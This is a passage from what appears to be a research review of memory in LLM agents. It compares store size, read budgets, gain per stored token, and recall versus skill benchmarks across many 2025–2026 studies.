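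These predictions depend on which memory methods the law permits, since ε* is the best result within a chosen class. The 1,000 refund decisions take 1,000 records if agents may only keep or delete original records, but one sentence is enough if they may also write rules, and the curve of error against storage shifts. Results differ considerably even among simple methods. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six policies for deciding what to forget in 300 simulated runs with five storage budgets, and a policy that combined several of the others had the best overall score. A frontier measured with today's methods can therefore shift when the methods change, even if the model and the size of the store stay the same.

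Allowing more methods or more storage can't make the frontier worse, because an agent can leave the extra unused. Actual systems can still do worse with more storage. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance peaked at an intermediate memory size. The law is therefore a poor guide to how a particular agent will perform with a larger store, though such a decline doesn't contradict it.

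The law remains a hypothesis. The paper's curves of error against capacity and reading, and of capacity demand against experience, come from formulas its researchers chose, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it. The measurements are separate from these curves and much narrower in scope. On LoCoMo, a larger read budget helped more when the store held the full history than when it held an eighth of it, which supports the idea that storage and reading depend on each other. In another test, the gain from one memory system turned negative as the agent saw more training dialogues. The exponents and the ranges over which they hold have not yet been measured, so the law predicts that a plateau will occur but not where.

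### Why a short text can be worth a lot to one reader

The scaling law holds the base model fixed, but the model largely determines how much text the agent needs. The instruction "Use the shop's usual refund rule" is enough only for a model that already knows the rule. The model must also be able to work out what follows from a text. A page of axioms may imply many theorems but be of little use to a model that can't find the proofs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure of what a limited observer can learn from data.

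Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, measures what a particular text is worth to a particular model. For a model that answers without first reasoning, the value in bits is

value = log₂ [probability of the answer with the text / probability without it]

A note that raises the chance of a correct program from 1/64 to 1/2 makes that program 32 times as likely, so the note is worth 5 bits regardless of its length. For models that reason first, Pass also counts the computation used for reasoning, and takes the median over many runs so that a rare lucky idea doesn't dominate the result. A note that leaves the chance of success unchanged but cuts that computation to an eighth is worth 3 bits. More computation can therefore replace part of what memory contributes, and this measure quantifies the trade-off.

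In a small demonstration, Pass gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the first step of the correct solution to each of twelve school math problems. The step helped throughout on six problems. On the other six, its effect was negligible, mixed or harmful, even though every step was correct. In a preliminary comparison, the same step also helped much less in the user's message than at the start of the model's own reasoning, so a memory's position in the prompt can matter as well as its content.

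Pass acknowledges a weakness in the measure. If the required output includes a long random string, a note that supplies the string gets a very high value, even though it contributes nothing to solving a problem. How meaningful the value is therefore depends on what counts as the answer.

For whole tasks, the corresponding quantity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) estimated this length by adapting models with compressed prompts, training examples or small sets of extra weights. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, three models that had only been pre-trained scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

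A 545-byte program is too small to contain school mathematics. The model had learned the mathematics in pre-training, and the program only had to elicit it. A small memory store can likewise have a large effect, and the size of the effect then reflects what was already in the weights. However, 545 bytes is a compressed size. The researchers compressed prompts and training examples using the model's own predictions, so wording that the model predicts well takes almost no space, and the same text could be much longer uncompressed.

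The benefit also shrinks when developers train the model further. After pre-training alone, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, the stage that prepares a model for use, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. The post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the change. Still, the result fits what Chen and colleagues found with software bugs, where the same memory system helped weaker models and hurt stronger ones.

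These lengths are upper limits, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can show that 4,358 bits are enough for a certain score, but not that 2,000 are too few. The lengths also don't include the work of finding the program.

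## Measured gain per stored token

The same text can help one model a lot and another not at all, so researchers have to measure a stored token's value by experiment. They can express the result as any of three ratios. Let G(B) be the gain when the store holds B tokens, and let r be the average number of stored tokens the agent reads per task.

average gain per stored token = G(B) / B

marginal gain = [G(B₂) − G(B₁)] / (B₂ − B₁)

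gain per token read = G(B) / r

The average gain is the total gain divided by the number of tokens in the store. The marginal gain is the slope of the curve of gain against store size, so it shows how much a little more storage would add. The gain per token read divides the gain by the number of stored tokens that enter the context window, which makes it the closest of the three to Mishra and Mishra's gain per dollar.

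Three invented systems show how the ratios can disagree.

| System | Stored tokens | Tokens read per task | Gain (points) | Gain after storing 10,000 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 50,000 | 500 | 15 | 15.5 |
| C | 20,000 | 4,000 | 8 | 12 |

System A has the highest average gain, at 5 points per thousand stored tokens, compared with 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. System B gains the most per token read, at 30 points per thousand, compared with 5 for A and 2 for C. System C has the highest marginal gain, at 0.4 points per thousand extra stored tokens, while B would gain 0.05 and A nothing. A developer with storage to spare should give it to C. But someone worried about how much memory adds to an agent's capability should look first at B, which has the largest gain even though its average per stored token is the lowest.

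### What to count as stored

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* counts all saved state that depends on the agent's experience, including vectors and indexes, and treats the number of text tokens as a measure of the textual part only. The rest can be larger than the text. In the paper's experiments, each vector has 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, one vector takes up 4,096 bytes, about ten times as many as a note of 100 English tokens. A program can recompute the vectors from the text, so they add no facts, but without them the agent may never find the note.

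Code is harder to count. In *Experience Rot* (2026), which studies what happens when an agent's experience goes out of date, some agents saved a reusable Python script along with their notes. Such a script can be short because it calls a large library or reads a data file, and its token count includes neither. The library belongs in the total if the agent installed it, and so does the file if the agent saved it. Vectors have no tokens, so it makes sense to report the text in tokens and the whole store in bytes.

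### Reading from small and large stores

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also tests two of the resources in its scaling formula, storage and reading, together on the recall test LoCoMo. An agent using the model Qwen3-30B answered 1,540 questions by searching the raw text of each conversation. The researchers tested four store sizes with four read budgets and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer and is reported here from 0 to 100.

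Raising the read budget from 512 to 2,048 tokens added 0.89 points when the store held one-eighth of the history and 3.82 points when it held all of it. These gains equal 0.58 and 2.49 points per thousand extra tokens read, so the gain was about four times as large with the full store. The two gains differ by 2.93 points (95% interval 2.06 to 4.02), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Both figures are slopes, so they don't show how much the first 512 tokens contributed. They are also calculated per token of budget, not per token the agent read, and the agent can't read more than the store contains. For example, if one-eighth of a conversation came to 1,200 tokens, the larger budget would give the agent only 688 more tokens to read, and the gain would be 1.29 points per thousand instead of 0.58.

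On LongMemEval, a recall test built from long chat histories, the same increase in the read budget raised accuracy from 35% to 44% with the full history stored. That is 5.9 points per thousand tokens read, more than twice the LoCoMo figure. This doesn't show that reading is more valuable on LongMemEval, because the test used only 100 selected samples and the two benchmarks were scored differently. A model judged whether each LongMemEval answer was right, while the F1 score used for LoCoMo counts matching words.

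A third experiment shows how a high score per token read can be misleading. The researchers gave an agent the facts that Mem0 extracted from nine of the LoCoMo conversations and compared three ways of reading them. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Way of reading | F1 | Tokens read | Seconds per answer | F1 per thousand tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the store | 4.63 | 730 | 0.154 | 6.3 |
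| Search results | 4.29 | 226 | 0.154 | 19.0 |
| Summary of search results | 3.91 | 44 | 0.367 | 89.8 |

The summary has the highest ratio and the lowest score. It also took more than twice as long, because a model had to read the search results before summarising them. The 44 tokens don't include the results it read. All three scores are very low, and without a score for an agent with no memory, we can't tell how much memory contributed to them.

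### More experience in a store of the same size

The average gain per stored token can change greatly even when the store's size limit is fixed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* tested Mem0 on IdeaBench, a benchmark for generating research ideas. The agent answered the same 50 questions at several points as it worked through 256 training dialogues, and the researchers subtracted the score of a reset run from its score. The store could hold 8,192 tokens, and the agent could read 1,024 per question.

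The gain was +7.10 points after 64 dialogues, but fell to −10.43 after 128 and −13.93 after 256. Dividing the gain by the limit, which never changed, gives +0.87 points per thousand tokens after 64 dialogues and −1.70 after 256. The store never reached the limit and levelled off at 3,858 tokens. Something about the added experience, or how Mem0 merged it with the old, must have caused the decline, but a ratio of gain to size would make it look like an effect of storage.

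A ratio is even less useful once the gain is negative. If an agent loses 10 points with a store of 2,000 tokens, it loses 5 points per thousand tokens. Adding 2,000 useless tokens would halve that figure without helping the agent. In the IdeaBench experiment, merging entries at regular intervals cut the store to about 1,800 tokens, but the final gains stayed negative.

The early benefit is also less certain than the later harm. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Neither limit affected the store, so the two sets of runs are effectively repeats of one experiment. The average gain over both sets was +3.18 points after 64 dialogues and −11.60 after 256, so the gain in the second set alone must have been about −0.7 and −9.3 points, respectively.

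### Sixteen times the budget, with little change

Alqithami's comparison of six forgetting policies covered a wider range of memory budgets (2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens). It used FiFA, a simulation in which groups of 15 agents socialise, plan projects, learn and deal with crises. Each combination of budget and policy ran ten times with different random seeds.

The budget had no statistically significant effect on any of the five measures (coherence, goal completion, social recall, privacy and cost efficiency), though overall scores rose slightly as it grew. Alqithami argues that the budget had little effect because the agents read only a limited selection of their memories at each step, so most of a larger store never reaches the model, and because summaries keep the store compact. If performance stays the same while the budget grows sixteenfold, the average gain per token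 of budget falls to a sixteenth of what it was.

But two of the measures had little room to change. Agents completed only about 6–8% of their goals under any policy, and at least 99% of the social facts they mentioned were correct. Social recall counts only the references an agent makes, so an agent that rarely mentions anyone can get a perfect score. FiFA also has no run without memory, so its results don't show how much, if anything, the first 2,000 tokens contributed.

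The paper's abstract ranks a policy that combines several others first, with an overall score of about 0.911, but the results table gives that policy 0.589, the lowest of the five policies. Deleting memories at random scores highest, at 0.635. The flat curve is better evidence that FiFA is insensitive to memory size than that agents in general need only 2,000 tokens.

### Adding history that doesn't help

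In most sweeps, a larger store also contains more useful information. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) enlarged the store without adding useful information. For each LongMemEval question, they kept the sessions containing the answer and added up to 400 complete but irrelevant conversations. The average history grew from 4,200 tokens to 1.03 million.

An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and the agent had called its memory no more than twice. The table shows the success rate for two memory systems, each tested on 2,000 questions per history size. HippoRAG searches a graph of linked information in a single pass, while LiCoMemory lets the agent search in several steps.

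| Model | HippoRAG, 4,200 tokens | HippoRAG, 1.03 million | LiCoMemory, 4,200 tokens | LiCoMemory, 1.03 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 58.2 | 53.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.6 | 63.5 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8 | 68.8 | 81.4 | 80.1 |

HippoRAG lost 16 to 20 points, so its marginal gain from the added text was negative. LiCoMemory lost almost nothing, but its score per stored token fell to about 1/250 of its earlier value because the researchers had added unneeded text.

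The systems also failed in different ways. HippoRAG never used more than two calls, so allowing more made no difference, but it gave more wrong answers as the history grew. With LiCoMemory and the longest history, Qwen3-8B exceeded two calls on 38.6% of questions, compared with 2.0% for Qwen3-235B. Allowing five calls raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 52.2% to 63.1%. A limit on search calls can therefore restrict a weak model much more than a strong one using the same store.

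Shao and colleagues conclude that any claim about how well memory scales should specify the model, the memory system, the range of sizes and the limit on searches. They tested irrelevant history but not outdated or contradictory entries. On LoCoMo, the losses were smaller.

### The few sweeps on tests of skill

Most curves so far come from question-answering tests on stored text. Experiments that vary the size of the store and then test a skill are much harder to find, and they usually measure that size in entries instead of tokens.

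In *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, an agent succeeded on 44.4% of its tasks without memory, 46.8% with up to 20 stored experiences and 48.0% with up to 50. The average gain from 0 to 50 was 0.07 percentage points per experience. Between 20 and 30 experiences, success fell to 43.2% when the agent could read only two at a time, a change of −0.36 points per experience. The researchers attribute the drop to a batch of experiences from very similar tasks crowding out others.

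*Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* also suggests that a memory store can become too crowded. The researchers stored lessons from mathematics, online shopping and software repair, grouped similar lessons into clusters, and kept one from each, so the number of clusters determined the size of the store. As the store grew, the lessons the agent retrieved became more similar to its current task, but performance was best at an intermediate size. A full store can return several versions of the same advice, while a smaller one is more likely to offer different approaches. When the researchers varied how much the agents read, those that read complete records did worse once the prompt became very long, while short lessons gave better results with fewer tokens.

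Other curves don't isolate the effect of the store's size. In *FLEX* (2025), accuracy rose from 81.2% to 94.2% as a library of experience grew from 1,001 to 1,904 items, or 1.4 points per hundred items. The agent was scored on the same problems it used to build the library, so part of the rise may come from remembering the answers. In *EMR* (2026), accuracy on separate medical test questions rose quickly and then levelled off. The library's growth slowed at the same time because the agent was finding fewer new lessons, so it is impossible to tell from the curve whether a larger library of equally new lessons would have kept helping.

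The steepest curve comes from *Memory scaling for AI agents* by Databricks, a company that sells databases for storing agents' memory. The company tested an agent that turns business questions into database queries. As Databricks added batches of labelled examples to the agent's memory, its score on unseen questions rose from near zero to 70%, about 5% above the score with instructions written by experts. The average number of reasoning steps fell from about 20 to 5. In a second test, 62 records of ordinary user conversations raised the score from 2.5% to over 50%, a gain of at least 0.77 points per record. Much of what the agent learned was which tables to use and what users meant by certain terms, so even though the questions were new, it may have improved mainly by learning facts about a particular database.

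The value of another entry also depends on whether it is still correct. In *Experience Rot*, agents with one, three or ten earlier tasks in their conversation succeeded on 97–100% of later tasks when that experience was still valid. When it was out of date, they succeeded on 46% of later tasks with one earlier task, 33% with three and 26% with ten.

### Stored rules that make agents worse

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares three kinds of agent memory over ten rounds of updates: complete records of the agent's attempts, general rules drawn from those records, and both together. Three models worked on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on other tasks.

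After ten rounds, agents with records alone succeeded on an average of 53.5% of test tasks, compared with 49.0% for rules alone, 49.3% for both and 40.6% without memory. Adding rules to the records cut the average gain from 12.9 to 8.7 points and lowered success in seven of the nine combinations of model and test. Llama-4-Scout did worst on the science tasks, where it succeeded 20.0% of the time with records, 7.2% with both and 9.4% without memory.

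Wang and colleagues suggest that an error can outlast the rule that introduced it. The agent acts on a mistaken rule and stores a record of what it did, and a later rule based on that record repeats the mistake. They found that flawed rules were associated with flawed successors, but did not prove that one caused the other. A simpler explanation for part of the harm is that records and rules share a fixed amount of space in the prompt and may crowd each other out.

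The agent with the best results, averaging 59.9%, stored only records. It wrote new advice for a task when that seemed useful, then discarded it. Wang and colleagues also varied how many records this agent could retrieve for the shopping and household tasks, using the model Qwen3-Coder-Next.

| Records retrieved | Household tasks (%) | Shopping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 46.0 |
| 5 | 96.0 | 54.0 |
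| 10 | 91.3 | 48.7 |

Going from one record to five added 2.5 points per record on household tasks and 2.0 on shopping. Going from five to ten lowered scores by about 1 point per record on both. This directly tests the read budget on tasks that require skill, but with only three settings and three random seeds.

Another of their experiments shows that token count is a poor guide to a rule's effect, because the effect depends on what the rule tells the agent to do. They tested Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 tasks in a simulated set of apps, using pairs of procedures that covered the same kind of situation, one correct and one wrong. The success rate was 23% with no procedures, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones.

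### A large effect from 816 tokens

*Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete figures for storage and reading. Its system turns an agent's experience into short procedures, each with start and stop conditions. It tests proposed changes against past attempts and deletes procedures that don't help. For Mastermind, a code-breaking game, it ended up with eight procedures of 102 tokens each, or 816 tokens in total.

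The table compares four of the six memory systems tested, all using Gemma-2-9B. Gain is the agent's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, minus the score of an agent without memory. The published figures for added prompt text seem to cover only the steps on which an agent retrieved something, so the amount read is each figure multiplied by the share of such steps.

| System | Stored tokens | Gain | Gain per thousand stored | Tokens read per step | Gain per thousand read |
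|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-Pro | 816 | 21.8 | 26.7 | 161 | 135 |
| G-Memory | 40,510 | 18.9 | 0.47 | 42 | 449 |
| Search over past games | 116,527 | 13.3 | 0.11 | 2,698 | 5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 391,706 | 15.8 | 0.04 | 179 | 88 |

Skill-Pro gains 57 times as much as G-Memory per stored token, but about a third as much per token read. Their actual gains differ by 2.9 points, a small difference compared with the 23-point standard deviation of Skill-Pro's scores. G-Memory scored slightly higher than Skill-Pro on the hardest version of the game.

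Mi and colleagues also report how often agents reuse what they have stored. Skill-Pro's agent used a stored procedure in 92.5% of games, while the other systems reused memories in 2% to 35%. But reuse doesn't measure benefit either. Agent Workflow Memory gained 15.8 points with a reuse rate of 8%, while a system called ExpeL gained 3.6 points with a reuse rate of 28.5%.

Learning from experience added 12.4 of the 21.8 points that Skill-Pro gained. The agent scored 38.8 without memory, 48.2 with only the general procedures the system starts with, and 60.6 with the final procedures.

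The same 816 tokens added 11.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 3.4 for Llama-3.3-70B and 3.0 for Gemma-3-4B. These estimates are noisy, but the gain from this one unchanged store ranges from about 4 to 27 points per thousand stored tokens, depending on the model.

### What experimenters should report

A single figure for gain per token leaves out most of what a reader needs to know, so it is better to publish the whole curve, from an empty store to an unlimited one, at several read budgets. On LoCoMo, the slope for reading changed fourfold with the size of the store, so a curve measured at one read budget can't be used to predict the curves at others.

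A report should label each curve with the model that wrote the store, the model that read it, the memory method and the tasks. For each point, it should give the store's size limit, its actual size, the amount of text read and the amount of experience used to build it. The IdeaBench result would be very hard to interpret without the amount of experience. The intervals should come from repeated runs on independent tasks and cover the gain itself, including noise in the reset run.

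Experimenters also need to say how they made the store smaller. For the LoCoMo curves, the researchers cut down a finished store, while on IdeaBench the agent wrote under a limit from the start. An agent that knows its limit may condense its notes or choose different ones. As with Luo and colleagues' restriction to a single notes file, cutting down a finished store shows what an agent would lose if someone imposed a limit today, while having it write under the limit shows what it could still achieve after adapting.

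Such a study is practical for short tasks. Five store sizes and three read budgets make 15 combinations, and a reset run makes 16. Running each one five times takes 80 runs of the task series for each model and memory method. Researchers who quote a slope can state its range and conditions, for example that with this model and method, and 1,000 tokens read per task, raising the store from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens added 3 points (95% interval 1 to 5), or 0.5 points per thousand stored tokens.

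## Tests of recall and tests of learned skill

Suppose a shopping agent orders a steel water bottle in the wrong size because it accepted the size preselected on the product page, and then saves notes about the mistake. Researchers can test whether the agent remembers the purchase or whether it shops better afterwards. The table gives an invented test item for each.

| | Recall test | Skill test |
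|---|---|---|
| Later request | "Which bottle did you order on May 2, and what was wrong with it?" | "Order a blue cotton pillowcase, queen size, for under $20." |
| Useful memory | The record of the purchase | The rule "select every option before paying" |
| Success | A correct answer | A correct order |

An agent can pass the recall test and fail the skill test if it kept the record but drew no lesson from it, or do the reverse if it kept only the lesson. Most of the evidence on agent memory comes from recall tests. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 memory systems and found that two recall tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, accounted for 62% of all pairings of a system with a benchmark.

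### How recall tests work and where scores stand

LoCoMo consists of ten long conversations, each spread over many sessions, and 1,986 questions about them. Some questions need a single fact, while others combine several facts or depend on when something happened. Some studies leave out the 446 adversarial questions, which are designed to mislead. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chat histories of 50 to 500 sessions. In both tests, the agent's software builds a memory store from the history, and the agent's only task is then to answer questions. A language model usually judges the answers.

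The best memory systems already score so high on LoCoMo that they have little room to improve. In *MIRIX-2.0*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several systems with GPT-4.1-mini, including one made by their company, MIRIX AI. Their system answered 91.4% of LoCoMo's non-adversarial questions correctly, compared with 91.0% for HyperMem, 82.9% for Mem0 and 58.4% for Graphiti. On LongMemEval-S, a shorter version of LongMemEval, their system scored 72.6% and the next best scored 58.3%.

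Scores from different studies aren't comparable. A-Mem, a system that links notes to one another, scored 68.3% on LoCoMo in those tests but 45–55% in *Harness the Memory*, which used different models and kept the adversarial questions.

LoCoMo's conversations are also short enough that an agent barely needs a memory system. In *Harness the Memory*, giving the model the whole conversation came second on LoCoMo with all three models tested, behind a method that builds a graph of people, things and their relations. On LongMemEval-S, the same approach scored only 11–19%, probably because the histories were too long for the models.

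### Four steps from a record to a better result

The four conditions for a memory to improve a result (preservation, access, use and effect) form a chain. For a task that the agent can't complete without the memory, the chance of success is therefore the product of four probabilities:

P(success) = P(preserved) × P(accessed, if preserved) × P(used, if accessed) × P(effective, if used)

Suppose the first two probabilities are both 0.95. In a recall test, an agent that has found the right fact usually only has to repeat it, so if the last two probabilities are close to 1, it scores about 0.90. In a practical task, the agent also has to notice that the memory applies, turn it into an action and carry that action out. If it uses the memory 60% of the time and the action works 70% of the time, it scores only 0.38 with the same store and search.

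A memory system can fail to find evidence that is still in its store. *Memory Tax* (2026) repeated each search for several rounds and counted how many rounds it took to find all the evidence for a question. In the first round, memory systems found the complete evidence for fewer questions than a plain search of the original text did. Sometimes the evidence was still in the store, but the systems had split it up, diluted it or reworded it.

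Stored skills have the same problem, because an instruction that fixes one kind of bug can do harm when the agent applies it to another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, tested an agent over 12 rounds of code repair. Without changing the stored skills, they raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 by retrieving only those learned from the same family of tasks.

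*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) studies the last two steps by following each memory from the moment it enters the context window. A language model judge examines what the agent already knew, what it did next and what happened as a result. This can detect the failure Mishra and Mishra found in MERIT, where agents often ignored a correct value that their search had returned.

Changes that improve recall can make an agent worse at using its memory. In *Harness the Memory*, retrieving more entries improved LoCoMo scores for every method tested but lowered success on ALFWorld's household tasks. One method, which stores strategies distilled from earlier attempts, lost about seven points when the agent retrieved five entries instead of one.

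The researchers suggest that extra entries draw the model's attention away from its surroundings. As an agent retrieved more, the share of attention going to retrieved text rose from 5% to 66% on LoCoMo and from 34% to 44% on ALFWorld. That text contains the answer on LoCoMo, but in ALFWorld's household tasks the agent also needs to attend to the room and the list of permitted actions. They measured attention in a smaller model than the one whose ALFWorld scores fell, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

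*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) separates recall from execution in a simulated robot task. The robot has to fetch an object from one of several closed drawers, having seen earlier which drawer it was in. With memory, it chose the right drawer in all 202 trials, so a recall test would have given it a perfect score. But it completed only 74.3% of the tasks, because its movements failed in the rest. Without memory, it completed 39.1%.

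### Rules that outlast the events behind them

An agent can also lose the details of its experience but keep the lesson. Skill-Pro's procedures help an agent play Mastermind but would be almost useless for answering questions about any particular game. In *Harness the Memory*, the method that distils strategies did best on ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B, succeeding on 32.1% of tasks compared with 22.4% without memory. The researchers didn't run it on the recall tests because it learns from attempts at tasks, and the conversations in those tests contain none.

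*MemAudit* (2026) provides related but weaker evidence. It had agents with five kinds of memory help simulated users, then tried to reconstruct facts about those users from what the agents had stored. The agents completed nearly all their tasks, but the full stores yielded only a moderate share of the facts, and the top search results yielded far fewer. An agent can therefore help a user successfully without keeping a good record of them. The agents might have managed many of these tasks without any memory, however, so the result doesn't show that general rules had replaced the missing facts.

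### Acting on what happened in earlier sessions

Some benchmarks combine recall with action. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks, with an average of about seven interdependent sessions each. In a shopping task, for example, the agent buys a facial cleanser in one session and a toner in the next. The instructions state that gel cleansers go with astringent toners, so the agent has to remember whether it bought a gel. The other tasks involve planning group trips, searching the web with a growing list of conditions, and working through proofs from mathematics and physics papers.

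He et al. tested thirteen systems, including models with the full history in context, plain search and dedicated memory systems. Average success ranged from 9% to 20%, and no system completed any group trip. These averages give the 20 physics problems as much weight as the 270 trips. If every task counts equally, no system exceeds about 11%.

He et al. contrast these results with the near-perfect scores that such agents achieve on LoCoMo. Mem0, for example, scored 82.9% on LoCoMo in the MIRIX-2.0 tests but averaged 13% on MemoryArena. The two figures come from different models, however, and MemoryArena's tasks would be hard even for an agent with a perfect memory, so the lower score doesn't prove that memory failed.

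The researchers checked this by giving agents the correct results of earlier sessions, along with short descriptions of how to reach them. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, from 6% to 11% in web search, from 0% to 5% in travel and from 1% to about 3% in shopping. So for most of these tasks, the main obstacle was using the information. The main results also include no agent without memory, so they don't measure how much memory helped any of the thirteen systems.

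Better memory makes much more difference in PraxisMemBench, a benchmark from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An agent helps each simulated user through 25 sessions with applications such as messaging and shopping. The user explains a preference or procedure once and leaves it out of later requests. The agent completed 83.9% of the tasks that required using tools when it was given exactly the right memories, but only 37.9% with the best real memory system.

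The same benchmark also includes questions about the user's history, and the systems that answer them well don't always do well on the tool tasks. BM25, a simple keyword search, scored 42.8 out of 100 on the questions and completed 15.1% of the tool tasks, while the memory of an agent program called Hermes scored 25.9 and completed 26.3%.

Neither MemoryArena nor PraxisMemBench mainly tests learned skill. Most of MemoryArena's tasks depend on an earlier choice or result. In PraxisMemBench, users tell the agent which procedure to follow, and an agent that remembers an instruction shows less learned skill than one that works out the procedure from its own mistakes.

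### Learning skills over a series of tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write their own procedures. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks become harder, and some later ones need skills that came up earlier. After each task, the agent gets feedback and may add a skill to its library or revise one.

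Working through the series raised scores in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, compared with starting fresh each time. The average gain was 0.071 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 16%. But the agent also kept its earlier conversation and feedback, which might have produced the gain without any skill library.

Guan and colleagues therefore tested a third condition in which the agent kept the conversation and feedback but couldn't write skills. They used GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare.

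| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fresh start on every task | 0.469 |
| Earlier conversation and feedback | 0.585 |
| Earlier conversation and feedback, plus a skill library | 0.582 |

The library did not improve the average score. These scores cover only tasks on which every condition produced a valid output, but the averages over all tasks, calculated from the published tables, are just as close (0.569 without the library and 0.568 with it). Similarly, Asawa and colleagues found in *Continual Learning Bench* that the full history did as well as most dedicated memory systems. In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, the researchers said that, in preliminary results, searching through past attempts had done worse than keeping them all in context.

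The library's effect depended on the kind of task, which the averages don't show. Agents with the library scored higher in five of six comparisons on tasks with one exact answer and tied in the sixth, but they scored lower in five of six on open-ended tasks. A written procedure seems to help when the output must follow a strict pattern and to hurt when it doesn't have to. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), which tests four ways of producing skills on several instances of each task, similarly reports that learned skills helped most on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow and could harm open-ended work.

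Some of the gain in *ContinualSkillBench* may come from learning how answers are graded. On exact-answer healthcare tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 with a fresh start and 0.857 with earlier feedback, whether or not it had a library. On open-ended healthcare tasks, feedback raised its score only from 0.396 to 0.596. An agent could achieve a gain like the one on exact-answer tasks by learning the expected answer format, which would be useful but wouldn't make it better at medicine.

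The design also limits how much a library could help. By one estimate, earlier tasks had covered only 35.5% of the core skills that later tasks needed. A library might help more in a series where earlier tasks covered more of those skills. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, another benchmark, AgentCL, uses controlled series of tasks in coding, research and reasoning to test whether agents can combine what they learned on different tasks.

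### Whether a skill transfers

An agent may improve only on the tasks it learned from. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev et al., 2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark that tests for this with 382 workplace tasks covering six professional roles and 22 skills, such as handling PDFs or writing database queries. The researchers specify which skills the agent receives for each task, so a failed search for skills can't affect the result.

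In one experiment, five systems used records of an agent's earlier attempts to revise hand-written skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. The table shows how many percentage points the revisions added to or subtracted from the share of checks the agent passed.

| System | Narrow experience, training tasks | Narrow experience, new tasks | Diverse experience, training tasks | Diverse experience, new tasks |
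|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | −1.7 | +0.4 | −2.5 | +8.3 |
| Hermes | +3.6 | −1.4 | +3.7 | +18.0 |
| Memento | −12.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| MemP | +13.9 | +2.5 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | +14.9 | −2.7 | −5.7 | −3.9 |

With narrow experience, EvoSkill improved most on its training tasks and did worst on new ones. A researcher who tested only the training tasks would have ranked it first. Diverse experience raised the average change on new tasks from about −0.2 to +4.9 points, although most of the increase came from Hermes and Codex.

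Skills also transferred poorly between roles. A PDF skill developed on project managers' tasks improved results on those tasks by 11.7 points, and one developed on data scientists' tasks did so by 6.2 points on theirs. When Belikova and colleagues swapped the two skills, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly summarise PDFs for executives, while data scientists extract data from them, so a procedure that suits one role can mislead an agent in the other.

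Skills transferred better between models when they drew on several models' attempts. These skills scored 73.1% on test tasks, compared with 36.0–59.4% for skills based on a single model's attempts. Weaker models' attempts were more useful than stronger models', perhaps because there is more to learn from the weaker models' mistakes. Chang and colleagues' joint memory, which also drew on more than one model's attempts, had a similar advantage.

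### One system on both kinds of test

The MIRIX-2.0 researchers also tested their system on skills. Agents learned from about 40 tasks in ALFWorld or WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agents on 134 new household tasks and 140 new shopping tasks. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over three runs with the model GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop |
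|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 31.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 66.9 | 25.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| MIRIX-2.0 | 76.4 | 37.4 |

MIRIX-2.0 had the highest average in both, but its ALFWorld scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so its lead over Agent Workflow Memory may be due to chance. MIRIX-2.0 raised success from 47.8% to 73.9% on tasks that involve heating something, but did worse than the agent without memory on three other types, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere. A stored routine may interfere with tasks that the agent already does well.

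ReasoningBank, which distils strategies from past attempts, made the agent worse on both tests. But in *Harness the Memory*, the strategy method that did best on ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B was based on ReasoningBank and added 9.7 points. When neither model has memory, GPT-6 Luna succeeds three times as often as Qwen3-32B, so it may benefit less from such strategies and be more easily harmed by the distraction.

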